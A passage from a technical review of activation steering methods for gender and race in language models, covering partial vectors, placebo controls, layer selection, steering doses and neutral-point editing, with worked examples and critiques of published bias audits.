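Ma also checked whether steering gender affected the other variables. Of 1,891 combinations of layer and coefficient, 320 produced a statistically significant relationship between the character's gender and giving, and 284 of those had no significant effect on the other variables. Most of the effects on other variables involved whether the character expected to meet the recipient.

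This is weaker support for partial vectors than it seems, because Ma added the partial vector's projection onto a "decision vector" (the difference between giving half and giving nothing) rather than the partial vector itself. The projection lies along the decision vector whichever attribute it came from. A projection for gender is therefore no longer guaranteed to be perpendicular to age or anything else, and it differs from a projection for age only in length and sign.

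### Does subtraction remove part of gender?

The main objection to partial vectors is that they may remove part of the model's representation of gender. Braun notes that some of the entanglement between gender and profession may be inherent in the features.

Suppose a nurse-minus-mechanic vector is (3, 0, 1). Its first number, which represents gender, is large because the model associates nurses with women. Subtracting the projection onto this vector from the gender vector (4, 0, 0) leaves (0.4, 0, −1.2). This removes nearly all of the gender component, so steering with the result would mainly make a character less like a nurse.

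Cyberey and colleagues deliberately keep such associations in their gender vectors. They assume that a model encodes gender both explicitly, in words like pronouns, and implicitly, in stereotyped traits and occupations, and they want their audits to test both. Ogasawara and colleagues found another limit when they tried to separate warmth from sycophancy. Some examples written to show only one trait showed both. Hardly any examples were warm without being sycophantic, and subtraction cannot supply a contrast that is missing from the data.

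A partial vector measures only what changes with gender when the model's representation of age stays the same. Subtracting age is therefore suitable for making a character female without making her younger, but not for finding out what the model associates with women.

Good evidence supports using subtraction to control for accidental differences between the prompts. In the experiment with skewed topics, removing the known topic direction raised the score from 0.306 to 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 from balanced data, so the subtraction can't have removed much of the intended concept. But the skew in that experiment came from the choice of examples. When the model itself links two attributes, such as gender and occupation, the reply is only partly convincing, because there may be no definite boundary between them.

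It helps to compute the occupation vector from prompts in which nurses and mechanics are equally often women, because this keeps at least the stated gender out of the vector to be subtracted. Randomising gender balances the prompts automatically. I would also want results for both the raw and the partial vector, and a check that the partial vector still changes something as basic as pronouns.

### Placebo and random vectors

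A vector can also change a model's output because of its length rather than its direction. The usual check is to add random vectors of the same length. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors left a quality score at about 3.22, while a vector for using analogies raised it to 3.94.

Random vectors sometimes have effects of their own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the share of outputs classed as social by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The real vector had a much larger effect, with shifts of 18 to 34 points relative to the random one. *GEMS* (2026) put three sets of random vectors through its whole procedure and got statistically significant effects in 4 of 18 conditions, when chance alone would give about one. These effects had no consistent direction, so the conclusion from a test with only one random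 vector could have depended on which vector was used.

Random vectors are also a fairly easy baseline to beat. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is typically about 0.016, so a random vector contains almost nothing of gender, age, tone or occupation. If a steering vector has a stronger effect than a random one, then its direction matters, but that direction could still represent something other than gender.

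Placebo vectors are stricter because they come from real prompts. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their procedure with pairs of names from the same racial group, and the resulting vectors were much shorter and changed far fewer mortgage decisions. For gender, one could pair women's names with other women's names. However, if the coefficient stays the same, a shorter vector changes the model's activations less, so part of the difference in decisions may come from length alone. Rescaling the placebo to the length of the real vector would show whether it does.

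Another kind of placebo keeps the original prompts and shuffles their labels. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reversed each contrasting pair with a probability of one half, which preserves the wording but destroys the consistent contrast. Shuffling needs many repetitions, as the earlier example shows. Its three matched pairs had differences of (4, −2, 0), (4, 0, −2) and (4, −4, 2). Reversing only the first gives an average of (1.33, −0.67, 0), which is shorter than the real gender vector but points in the same direction. Other shuffles point the opposite way, so the average effect is zero even though individual shuffled vectors may have large effects. The real vector should therefore be compared with the whole spread of shuffled results.

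Raj tested 20 shuffled vectors and 20 random ones for each of 109 steering settings across four models. A third control used random vectors scaled to change the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the average change for all three controls was near zero. Raj steered behaviours such as sycophancy and refusal, so the same test on gender could give different results.

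*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also requires that a control direction reverse the effect, a check that random vectors can't provide. If a "female" vector makes "she" more likely than "he", its "male" counterpart should do the opposite.

### Agreement between independent datasets

If a vector mostly reflects quirks of one dataset, a vector computed from a different dataset should point in a different direction. Cyberey and colleagues computed race vectors from dialect and from texts about racial identity. Comparing these vectors is a useful test because the sources have little in common. The dialect vector could easily reflect slang and spelling, while the vector from the identity texts, some of which imitate another group, could reflect stereotypes about how that group writes.

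The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.70 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.68 in Ministral-8B and 0.58 in Saul-7B, a model for legal texts whose two vectors came from different layers. These similarities are far higher than random directions would give, but at 0.58 only about a third of one vector's squared length lies along the other, compared with about 70 percent at 0.84. The agreement makes it unlikely that either vector is only an artefact of its source, although both could still reflect a stereotype present in both datasets.

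Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, so Ma also reports the dot product. In Ma's model, the gender vector was moderately aligned with the decision vector, but their dot product was tiny after controlling for the other variables.

Cosine similarity also depends on the scale of each number in the activation, which can be partly arbitrary. In the worked example, the gender and age vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.45. Doubling the second number in every activation changes this to −0.71, but a later layer could compute the same output by halving its weight on that number. Partial vectors have the same problem, because these scales also determine which vectors are perpendicular.

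Cosine similarity also doesn't predict very well what a vector will do. Raj steered one behaviour while measuring another, in 1,176 combinations of behaviours, models and layers. The rank correlation between the similarity of two vectors and the effect of one on the other's behaviour was 0.29. Without the signs, it was 0.04, so similarity weakly predicted the direction of the effect and barely predicted its size. In the audit by Cyberey and colleagues, the two race vectors for Llama-3.1-8B had opposite effects on simulated university admissions despite a similarity of 0.84, though both effects were close to zero.

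Low similarity between vectors doesn't prove failure either. Braun compared seven ways of writing the prompts for the same behaviours, and the resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well.

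## Choosing the layer

The difference-of-means formula gives a separate vector for every layer, so a 32-layer model has 32 candidates, and most researchers steer with only one of them. One way to choose is to add each candidate to the model's activations and measure how the output changes. The other is to score the candidates, without steering, by how well they separate held-out prompts by gender. Scoring takes much less compute, but the layer where gender is easiest to read is often not the layer where it is easiest to change.

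### Sweeping all the layers

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, chose the layer for a bias vector by measuring accuracy at each layer on 2,200 questions from BBQ, a dataset designed to elicit stereotyped answers, and keeping the layer with the highest accuracy. In all six of their models, this was between layers 13 and 15, roughly a third to a half of the way up.

Whether steering helps or harms performance can depend on the layer. *TopoSteer* (2026) found that steering Llama-8B-Instruct at early layers left performance near the unsteered baseline, steering at layer 15 improved it, and steering at other layers made it worse.

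Sweeps are slow, though. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 layers with five coefficients each, which took 110 runs for every behaviour in every model. If the output is open-ended text, a person or another model also has to judge each run.

A sweep also picks the layer that does best, and part of that layer's lead will usually be luck. Ma tried 1,891 combinations of layer and coefficient, of which about 95 would look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, so it is important to choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another. This matters even more in a bias audit, because an auditor who picks the layer with the largest effect on decisions about women will tend to report a large effect.

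Comparisons between layers also depend on the length of the added vector relative to that of the activation. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that activation length grew exponentially with depth in every model it tested, so a vector of fixed length disturbs early layers more than late ones. This may partly explain why, in *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large coefficients hurt accuracy in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B and later layers generally did better. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* avoids this problem by setting the vector's length to a fixed fraction of the activation's length. The problem is smaller for raw difference-of-means vectors because they also tend to grow longer with depth.

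### Scoring the vectors without steering

Cyberey and colleagues developed a criterion for gender that needs no steered outputs. It uses the disparity score $s_p$ from their weighting method (positive for female answers, negative for male ones). They compute a vector at each layer from one half of their data and project prompts from the other half onto it. A prompt counts as an error if its projection and its disparity score have opposite signs. The layer's score is the root mean square error:

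$$\text{RMSE}_\ell = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} e_p\, s_p^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of held-out prompts, and $e_p$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose six held-out prompts have disparity scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.4. A vector that puts only the second prompt on the wrong side scores $\sqrt{0.16/6}$, or about 0.16. A vector that misplaces only the first scores about 0.33, because the model was more confident in that answer. A score of zero means that every prompt falls on the correct side.

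The researchers choose the layer with the lowest error, leaving out the 5 percent of layers closest to the output. In a 40-layer model, this excludes the last two. They take the exclusion from earlier work on refusal. It seems sensible for gender too, since the activations just below the output mostly reflect the word the model is about to produce.

The table shows the layers this criterion selected for plain difference-of-means vectors and for the weighted vectors that Cyberey and colleagues prefer.

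| Model | Layers in model | Layer, plain vector | Layer, weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 29 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 26 | 25 |
| Ministral 8B | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 24 | 19 | 19 |
| Qwen 7B | 32 | 26 | 29 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 40 | 37 | 37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 | 29 | 27 |

All of these layers are in the last 30 percent of the model, much later than the ones Li and colleagues found by sweeping. This is probably largely because the two methods measure different things. The disparity score describes the model's next word, so projections should match it best in layers where that word is mostly determined. A sweep for less stereotyped answers is not biased toward late layers in this way.

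In their later audit of simulated decisions, Cyberey and colleagues again chose the layer on validation prompts. They used the same prompts to scale the vector, so that coefficients from −1 to 1 match the range of disparity scores. They say they avoided a sweep for efficiency. Their approach also prevents the auditor from picking the layer that makes the model look most biased, because the auditor chooses the layer before seeing any steered decisions.

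Hundia and colleagues used a different score, Braun's discriminability index. It is the distance between the two groups' average projections divided by the typical spread within a group:

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}(P^+) - \text{mean}(P^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}(P^+) + \text{var}(P^-)\right)}}$$

$P^+$ and $P^-$ are the projections of the two groups. In the earlier three-number example, the average projections of the female and male prompts are 4.47 apart. The sample variances are 1.8 and 0.2, which average to 1, so $d'$ is also 4.47.

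Unlike the error criterion, this index can still rank layers where every prompt falls on the correct side. Hundia and colleagues tested it on five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination, in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest index gave a median of 83 percent of the best layer's improvement. Trying the top three layers and keeping the best gave 97 percent, with 15 runs instead of 110.

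For open-ended text, the results depended on which tokens the vector came from. Vectors averaged over the whole response had a median of 89 percent at the top layer and 100 percent for the best of three. The corresponding figures were 33 and 90 percent for vectors from the last token of the response, and 80 and 99 percent for vectors from the last token before the response, the position that many gender studies use. For vectors from this position, the top layer was sometimes a poor choice, scoring 0.44 for hallucination in Llama 3.1 when the best layer scored 0.97.

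Hundia and colleagues compute the index from the same prompts as the vector, so even pure noise would appear to separate the groups. With 300 unmatched prompts in each group and noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, $d'$ would be about 5. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation should be smaller, but computing the index on held-out prompts would avoid it altogether. The experiment also covered no social attributes, and because its sweeps started at layer 10, it didn't test whether the index would wrongly favour the earliest layers.

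### Readable layers and steerable layers

Steering can fail at layers where a classifier reads information accurately, most clearly at early layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a linear classifier at each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. The classifiers were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect on the probability of the target word.

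A classifier can separate two groups of prompts using any difference between them, even one that no later layer uses. If a prompt contains the word "she", a trace of the word is present from the embedding onwards, and a classifier will detect it. But steering works only if the later layers turn the added direction into a different output.

Billa's own predictor uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an earlier activation to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. For five kinds of simple completion, the correct word never ranked first in layers 0 to 15 and began to do so only in layers 18 to 24. Steering worked in those late layers. At layer 22, a Paris vector changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect.

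The layer with the highest logit lens accuracy was the best or nearly the best layer to steer for four of the five kinds of completion, but for geography it was three layers too late and gave 0.1 percent of the best layer's effect. Choosing a layer this way requires a single correct next word, so the method suits pronouns better than personas.

Gender was one of Billa's exceptions. The logit lens accuracy reached 0.50, but steering raised the probability of the target word by only 0.012. A starting probability of about 0.4 for "she" leaves plenty of room for improvement, so Billa's suggestion that it left little isn't very convincing. It may matter more that the prompts were split equally between two answers. A model that always ranked the same pronoun higher would also score 0.50, so the lens may not have been detecting gender at all.

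Speech models provide a more direct comparison of classifier accuracy and steering. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found that in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, classifiers identified the speaker's sex or gender best at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23. Across layers, the correlation between classifier accuracy and the benefit of steering was essentially zero. For age in another speech model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and the best layers were 13 for classification and 12 for steering. Classifier accuracy can therefore be a good guide to the steering layer for one attribute and useless for another, although these two results also come from different models.

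The effect of steering at one layer can fade before it reaches the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) chose layer 9 because classifiers for all its concepts performed about best there, then steered along the classifiers' weights. This didn't change the model's behaviour. Measurements showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers, which the paper attributes to self-repair, a tendency of later layers to undo a disturbance. Steering over a range of layers carried the effect through to the output, but it also added the vector several times, so the total amount of steering was probably larger.

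The two methods can lead to the same choice of layers. In the models that Li and colleagues tested, classifiers for biased answers were also most accurate in the middle layers, and in Mistral 7B their accuracy exceeded 90 percent from layer 14. But accuracy was still above 87 percent at the last layer in every model, so it would have been a weak reason to rule out the later layers.

A reasonable compromise is to use a separability score to find about three promising layers, steer at each with the same dose, and choose among them on held-out prompts. Results from Hundia and colleagues suggest that this loses little. It seems wise to include at least one middle layer in a gender study, even if it scores lower, because the score may favour late layers that mainly represent the next word.

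### Race and mortgage decisions in Gemma 3

Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage study shows how far reading a social attribute can diverge from steering it. They gave Google's 48-layer Gemma-3-12B their 1,500 pairs of applications, each pair differing only in a racially associated name. They blocked every output token except "A" to approve and "B" to deny.

Gemma approved applications from the two groups at almost identical rates, 27.27 percent for White-associated names and 27.13 percent for Black-associated names. It approved only the White-named applicant in 12 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 10. The logit difference between "A" and "B", which measures the model's confidence, showed no significant racial gap either.

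Tripathy and Buckmann still found a difference in activations when they subtracted the average for White-associated names from the average for Black-associated names at the last token of the prompt. The length of this difference vector grew from about zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

To test whether the vector could affect decisions, they took 100 of the pairs, in which Gemma had approved 32 White-named applicants and 31 Black-named ones. They steered at every second layer with coefficients from 5 to 40 and measured the flip rate, the share of decisions that changed. Moving the 32 approved White-named applications towards the Black average had a strong effect only in layers 18 to 24, where a coefficient of 40 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Steering early or late layers had little effect, even though the vector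 was longest in the late ones. The within-race placebo vectors had much less effect.

Steering was also asymmetric. Moving denied Black-named applications towards the White average produced far fewer approvals, and the remaining combinations of group and direction also had little effect. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model has a latent, one-directional bias that tests of its ordinary decisions would miss.

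They then tested whether the long vectors in late layers were just accumulated noise by injecting the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 at layer 24, where steering worked. The vector from layer 46 flipped all 32 approvals at α = 10. At low coefficients, the late vectors were more effective than layer 24's own vector. They take this to mean that the model keeps amplifying racial information relevant to the decision while its later layers learn not to use it.

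The other two models also treated the two groups about equally and had vectors that grew with depth, but steering affected them differently. In Qwen2.5-14B, the asymmetry was reversed, so steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names, and the sensitive layers came later. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering didn't reliably flip the answers. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below one half, so the model would often have written something else if its answers hadn't been restricted.

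### Were the doses equal?

At layer 24, the vector was about 1 percent as long as a typical activation. Scaling it by α = 40 makes it about 40 percent as long, which is a large addition. If the vector is roughly perpendicular to the activation, adding the scaled vector turns the activation by about 22 degrees.

The steering push is also 40 times the average difference between the two groups of names, and that difference had almost no effect on decisions in the unsteered model. The flips show that a large enough push along this direction can change Gemma's decisions. They are much weaker evidence that race affects its normal decisions.

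The comparison between middle and late layers is more reliable. At both layer 24 and layer 46, the vector was about 1 percent as long as the activation, so equal coefficients gave about equal doses. Too small a dose therefore can't explain why steering failed at layer 46. The failures in the earliest layers are less informative, because little information about the name had reached the last token there and the vector was close to zero.

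Even so, the model may not have learned to ignore race in its late layers. Near the output, the logits depend almost linearly on the activation. If the unsteered model has the same average logit difference between "A" and "B" for both groups, then the steering vector, which is the difference between their average activations, can have almost no component that affects that choice. Adding even 40 times this vector should therefore do very little. The argument is weaker in earlier layers, because more of the layers that follow can respond to the vector nonlinearly.

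The cross-layer comparison has a more serious problem, because equal coefficients did not give equal doses. Each vector was about 1 percent as long as the activations at its own layer, so if activations are four times as long at layer 46 as at layer 24, the layer 46 vector is also about four times as long. Injecting it at layer 24 with α = 10 would then give the same 40 percent dose as layer 24's own vector with α = 40. The true factor is probably higher than four, since the layer 46 vector is about 1,200 long and the researchers describe layer 24 as the point where the difference begins to grow. If the factor is ten, α = 10 would add a vector as long as the activation itself.

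The late vectors' stronger effect is therefore about what one would expect from their length alone. Showing that their direction matters more would require rescaling them to the length of layer 24's vector. Random vectors of the same length as the late ones, injected at the same layer, would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the disturbance. Without these comparisons, the experiment gives some reason to think the late vectors are more than noise, but it doesn't establish that the model amplifies a signal relevant to the decision.

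The sudden drop in the last layer, from 1,200 to 8, may also be partly an artefact. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret it as a final safeguard that suppresses racial differences. However, the software library they used normally normalises the last layer's activations before returning them, and this change of scale could explain the drop. The vector's length relative to the activation's length would be a better test.

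The asymmetry could arise because flip rates depend on how confident the model was before steering. Many of the denied applicants had very low credit scores, and Gemma's logit difference shifted further towards approval as scores rose above about 600. The same push could therefore turn a narrow approval into a denial without overturning a firm denial. The researchers already measure the logit difference for unsteered decisions, and comparing how much steering changes it would separate this effect from a real difference between the two directions. The reversal in Qwen also makes the flips in Gemma weak evidence of a general bias against Black applicants in language models.

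Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that Llama may have failed because it is smaller. It seems at least as likely that the steering was too strong, since the same coefficients can disturb one model much more than another.

### Why patching can favour the earliest layers

The largest effects in *It's How You Ask*, the study of writing styles associated with women and men, were in the earliest layers, which seems to contradict the mortgage results. Van Koevering and Field used activation patching, which replaces the activation on one prompt with the activation on a matched prompt at the same layer. They had 1,034 pairs of workplace requests, such as a direct request for an email and a version with more hedges and uses of "we". In the 28-layer Llama 3.2 3B, they patched activations from prompts in the style associated with men into the matched prompts in the style associated with women.

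The KL divergence measures how much the next-token probabilities changed. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. It was 6.4 to 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22, a fairly modest decline of about 16 percent. A classifier also told the two styles apart best at layer 5, with 98.8 percent accuracy.

Patching and steering can have their largest effects at different layers because they change different things. Patching brings in everything that differs between two prompts, including every hedge and change of wording. Steering adds the same average direction for every prompt. In an early layer, much of the difference between the styles is still tied to individual words, so an average captures little of it. By the middle layers, the model may have combined these clues into a more general feature that a single direction can represent.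 An early patch also changes the input to nearly all the remaining layers, so it can have a large effect even if the model processes style mostly in much later ones.

The KL divergence also counts every change in the output, including changes unrelated to style. A value of 6.5 in natural logarithms corresponds to probabilities that differ by a factor of several hundred, which is surprisingly large for two requests for the same email. The rewritten prompts differ in length and wording, so their tokens don't line up, and some of the effect may come from mismatched activations disrupting the model. Flip rates in the mortgage study count only changes from one decision to the other.

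Van Koevering and Field took the steering vector that made their model hedge more from layer 5 and scaled it to unit length. Small positive coefficients gave coherent text, but large coefficients of either sign, up to 30, made it incoherent. They attribute the narrow usable range to entanglement between style and other features that the model needs for coherent text. But activations have small norms in early layers, so a coefficient of 30 could easily be too large there. They steered only at the layer where the classifier did best, and a later layer might have allowed a wider range.

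## Adding the vector and setting its strength

Once a researcher has chosen a vector and a layer, steering is a single addition:

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

To steer the model, we add α times the vector to the activation at layer $\ell$, and the later layers run on the result. In the worked example, the first male-marked prompt had the activation (−1, 3, 2), and the partial vector for gender was (4, 0, 0). With α = 1, the sum is (3, 3, 2), which lies as far along the gender direction as the average female-marked prompt. Because the vector is female minus male, a negative α steers towards "male".

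The formula doesn't specify which tokens to steer, whether to steer at one layer or several, or whether to rescale the vector first. Turner and colleagues usually searched coefficients from 3 to 20 and noted that values below 15 are typical, but these values are hard to interpret without knowing the other choices.

Steering adds up across layers, so adding the same vector at ten layers can amount to nearly ten times as much steering as adding it at one. According to Cyberey and colleagues, the usual practice is to steer only at the layer the vector came from.

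### Which tokens to steer

The researcher can steer the whole prompt, only its last token, only the generated tokens, or all tokens. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compared these four options using difference-of-means vectors, and the usable coefficients differed widely. For a Llama model, the largest coefficient tested was 80 for the last prompt token or the generated tokens, 5 for the whole prompt and 3 for all tokens. For a Gemma model, the figures were 50, 5 and 3. A coefficient of 5 could therefore be near the limit or have little effect, depending on which tokens are steered.

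Steering a single prompt token can affect the whole answer through attention. As *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains, any word that changes as a result becomes part of the context for later words. Steering the generated tokens also changes their activations directly.

For gender, the choice of which tokens to steer matters most when the prompt already contains clues. If the prompt contains "he" and the researcher steers only the generated tokens towards "female", attention can still bring in information from the unsteered "he", which works against the vector. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives this as the reason for steering just before the output layer, since attention to unsteered positions partly undoes a change made at an earlier layer. Steering the prompt as well should reduce the problem.

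Most methods add the same vector at every token they steer, including commas and words like "the". *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that a written instruction instead changes activations by different amounts at different tokens. Steering every generated token also tends to make the text less fluent as the effect grows, according to *Right Token, Right Time* (2026).

### Converting coefficients to doses

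The dose is the length of the added vector relative to the length of the activation:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v_\ell\rVert}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert}$$

The right measure of the vector's strength is its length relative to the activation's, because Llama and similar models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. Adding a vector of length 10 modestly changes the next layer's input if the activation has length 100, but dominates that input if the activation has length 5.

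In the worked example, the activation (−1, 3, 2) has a length of $\sqrt{14}$, or about 3.74, and the partial vector has a length of 4, so the dose at α = 1 is 1.07. Shortening the vector to unit length first, as Kang and colleagues do, would reduce that dose to 0.27.

In real models, a single difference between two groups is usually a much smaller part of the activation. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear vectors in a model that handles images and text, reports activation lengths of about 244 to 391 and vector lengths of 33 to 59, so the vector was about a seventh as long as the activation. According to the paper, scaling the vector to the activation's length would have produced degenerate text.

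By contrast, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* rescales every vector to the length of the average activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses the length of each token's activation instead and tests α from 0 to 1. The table shows how much the steering strength at α = 1 varies between studies.

| Study | Vector that α multiplies | Dose at α = 1 |
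|---|---|---|
| Tripathy and Buckmann, layer 24 | Raw difference of means | About 0.01 |
| *FearCaut-Qwen* | Raw difference of means | About 0.14 |
| *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* | Difference rescaled to the average activation's length | About 1 |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* | Unit vector times the token's activation length | Exactly 1 |
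| Kang and colleagues | Unit vector | 1 divided by the activation's length |

The same coefficient can therefore give doses that differ a hundredfold. Even within one method, coefficients don't transfer between models, because activations tend to be longer in larger models, as *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* notes. To handle this, Raj sweeps the coefficient within each layer and reports the dose alongside it, which seems the most useful practice for comparing studies.

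The relative strength of steering still depends on which activation length the vector is scaled to. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) scales it to a multiple of the average activation length on one of the two contrast sets, so every token gets the same added vector. If a token's activation is three times the average length, the added vector has only a third of the intended strength relative to that activation. The per-token rule would make the vector three times as long for that token.

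A dose also doesn't show how unusual the steered activation is. In the mortgage experiment, a dose of 0.4 was 40 times the average difference between the two groups of names. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, the same dose would be about three times the difference between fearful and neutral inputs. Steering in the mortgage experiment therefore goes much further beyond anything in the contrast sets, so it helps to report the multiple of the raw difference as well as the dose.

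*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that the probability of the intended concept tends to follow an S-shaped curve as steering strength increases, so researchers need to try several strengths.

### Steering each activation by its own projection

Plain addition gives every input the same push, whether the model already represents the person as strongly female, weakly female or male. This is a problem when the aim is to reduce gender bias, because some inputs need a push in one direction and some in the other. Cyberey and colleagues therefore scale the push by the activation's own projection:

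$$h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

Here $\hat v$ is the vector scaled to unit length, and $h \cdot \hat v$ is the projection of $h$ onto $\hat v$. The formula is applied at every token position in one layer.

Setting α = −1 removes the projection. In the example, $\hat v$ is (1, 0, 0) and the projection of (−1, 3, 2) is −1, so removal gives (0, 3, 2). A female-marked activation such as (3, 1, 2) becomes (0, 1, 2). The first activation moves by 1 and the second by 3, in opposite directions, and the researcher does not need to know either input's gender in advance. Setting α = −2 flips the sign of each projection but keeps its size.

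Positive coefficients are less useful because they push each activation further towards the side it is already on, although Cyberey and colleagues describe them as steering towards "female". With α = 1, for example, the male-marked activation's projection goes from −1 to −2. An activation with a projection of zero doesn't move, whatever the coefficient. The method is therefore better for weakening or reversing a gender signal than for setting it to a chosen value.

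Repeating removal at several layers also has a different effect from repeating addition. If the direction stays roughly the same across layers, each removal after the first takes out only what the current layer has written along that direction. The total change therefore doesn't grow with every layer as it does with repeated addition.

### Why zero is not neutral

Removing the projection sets it to zero, on the assumption that zero is neutral. In the example, projections on the partial vector average −1 for the male-marked prompts and 3 for the female-marked prompts. The neutral prompts from the earlier example averaged (1, 2, 4), which gives a projection of 1. Zero is much closer to the male average than to the female one, so removing the projection makes every input moderately male.

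This happens because the prompts share a component unrelated to the difference between women and men. The average over all six gendered prompts is (1, 2, 2), and its projection on the gender direction is also 1. In a real model, the shared component could come from the prompts' language, their format or the fact that they describe a person. A projection of zero would be neutral only if the shared component were perpendicular to the gender direction.

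Cyberey and colleagues applied a gender vector to a new dataset, in which a model fills in a missing pronoun. In the smallest Qwen model, most of the projections were on the female side, even for sentences where the model preferred male pronouns. Removal therefore did too little for the male-leaning sentences, and increasing the strength to α = −1.5 didn't help. The researchers then kept the vector's direction but reset its neutral point. They averaged the activations of a third of the new sentences and subtracted this average before computing projections. This moved more of the pronoun scores close to zero, and α = −2 now gave the expected mirror image.

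Affine editing avoids the problem by moving the projection to a chosen value instead of zero. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, use the midpoint between the two groups:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - b)\,u, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mu_F \cdot u + \mu_M \cdot u)$$

Here $\mu_F$ and $\mu_M$ are the two group averages, and $u$ is a unit vector along the gender direction. In the example, the midpoint $b$ is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the edit changes (−1, 3, 2) to (1, 3, 2) and the female-marked activation (3, 1, 2) to (1, 1, 2).

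Karvonen and Marks used this edit on models that screen job applicants, at every token and every layer. In their preliminary tests, setting the projections to zero worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suggest that Gemma-3's exceptionally long activation vectors may be responsible. That seems plausible, because zero would be far from any ordinary projection if the activations shared a large component, but they didn't test it separately.

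Their version divides each entry of the difference of means by its standard deviation before computing $u$, which gives less weight to entries that vary a lot. This turns $u$ away from the plain difference of means, so some of the difference between the groups' averages can remain after the edit. Their version also subtracts the race and gender components separately, which removes the shared part twice if the two directions overlap. The joint formula for partial vectors solves this problem.

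Steering can also move only the activations that are not yet on the desired side of a boundary. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does this for traits of the model's behaviour. For each token whose projection $\rho$ is below a boundary $m$, it adds $2\alpha(m - \rho)$ along the direction. With a boundary of 1 in the gender example, α = 0.5 moves (−1, 3, 2) to the boundary, at (1, 3, 2), and α = 1 moves it to its mirror image, (3, 3, 2). An activation that already projects to 3 doesn't move, whereas adding 4 to every projection would move it to 7.

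### Resetting to a neutral point

For their audit of simulated decisions, Cyberey and colleagues wanted a coefficient that would mean the same thing for every input. Their method first moves the activation to a neutral point and then adds a calibrated amount:

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat v + \alpha k\,\hat v, \qquad \rho = (h - \bar h_0) \cdot \hat v$$

The average activation on neutral prompts is $\bar h_0$, so $\rho$ measures how far the input lies from neutral. The coefficient α runs from −1 for male to 1 for female, and $k$ converts it into a distance.

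To calculate $k$, they use validation prompts and the disparity scores from their weighting method (positive for female answers, negative for male ones):

$$k = \left|\frac{\rho^+ - \rho^-}{s^+ - s^-}\right|$$

The plus signs mark the 90th percentile among prompts with positive scores, and the minus signs mark the 10th percentile among prompts with negative scores. The numerator is the range of projections from strongly female to strongly male prompts, and the denominator is the corresponding range of disparity scores.

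The example has only six gendered prompts, too few for percentiles, so the calculation uses their extremes instead. Measured from the neutral average, their projections run from −3 to 3. Their disparity scores run from −0.8 to 0.8, so $k$ is 6/1.6 = 3.75. The activation (−1, 3, 2) has $\rho$ = −2, and α = 0 moves it to (1, 3, 2). Setting α = 0.8 adds another 3 to the first coordinate, giving (4, 3, 2). The activation then has the same gender projection as the most female prompt, which had a disparity score of 0.8.

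The midpoint edit also gave (1, 3, 2), but only because the example's neutral prompts lie exactly halfway between the other two groups. If a model represented people of unstated gender as somewhat male, the neutral point would be closer to the male average than the midpoint is.

Resetting also erases differences in degree between prompts. The three male-marked prompts have projections of −1, −2 and 0. Adding the vector at α = 1 moves them to 3, 2 and 4, which preserves their differences, while resetting gives all three the same projection. Resetting is helpful in an audit, where clues left in an application would otherwise add to the steering. It is less suitable for writing about different characters, who would normally express gender to different degrees.

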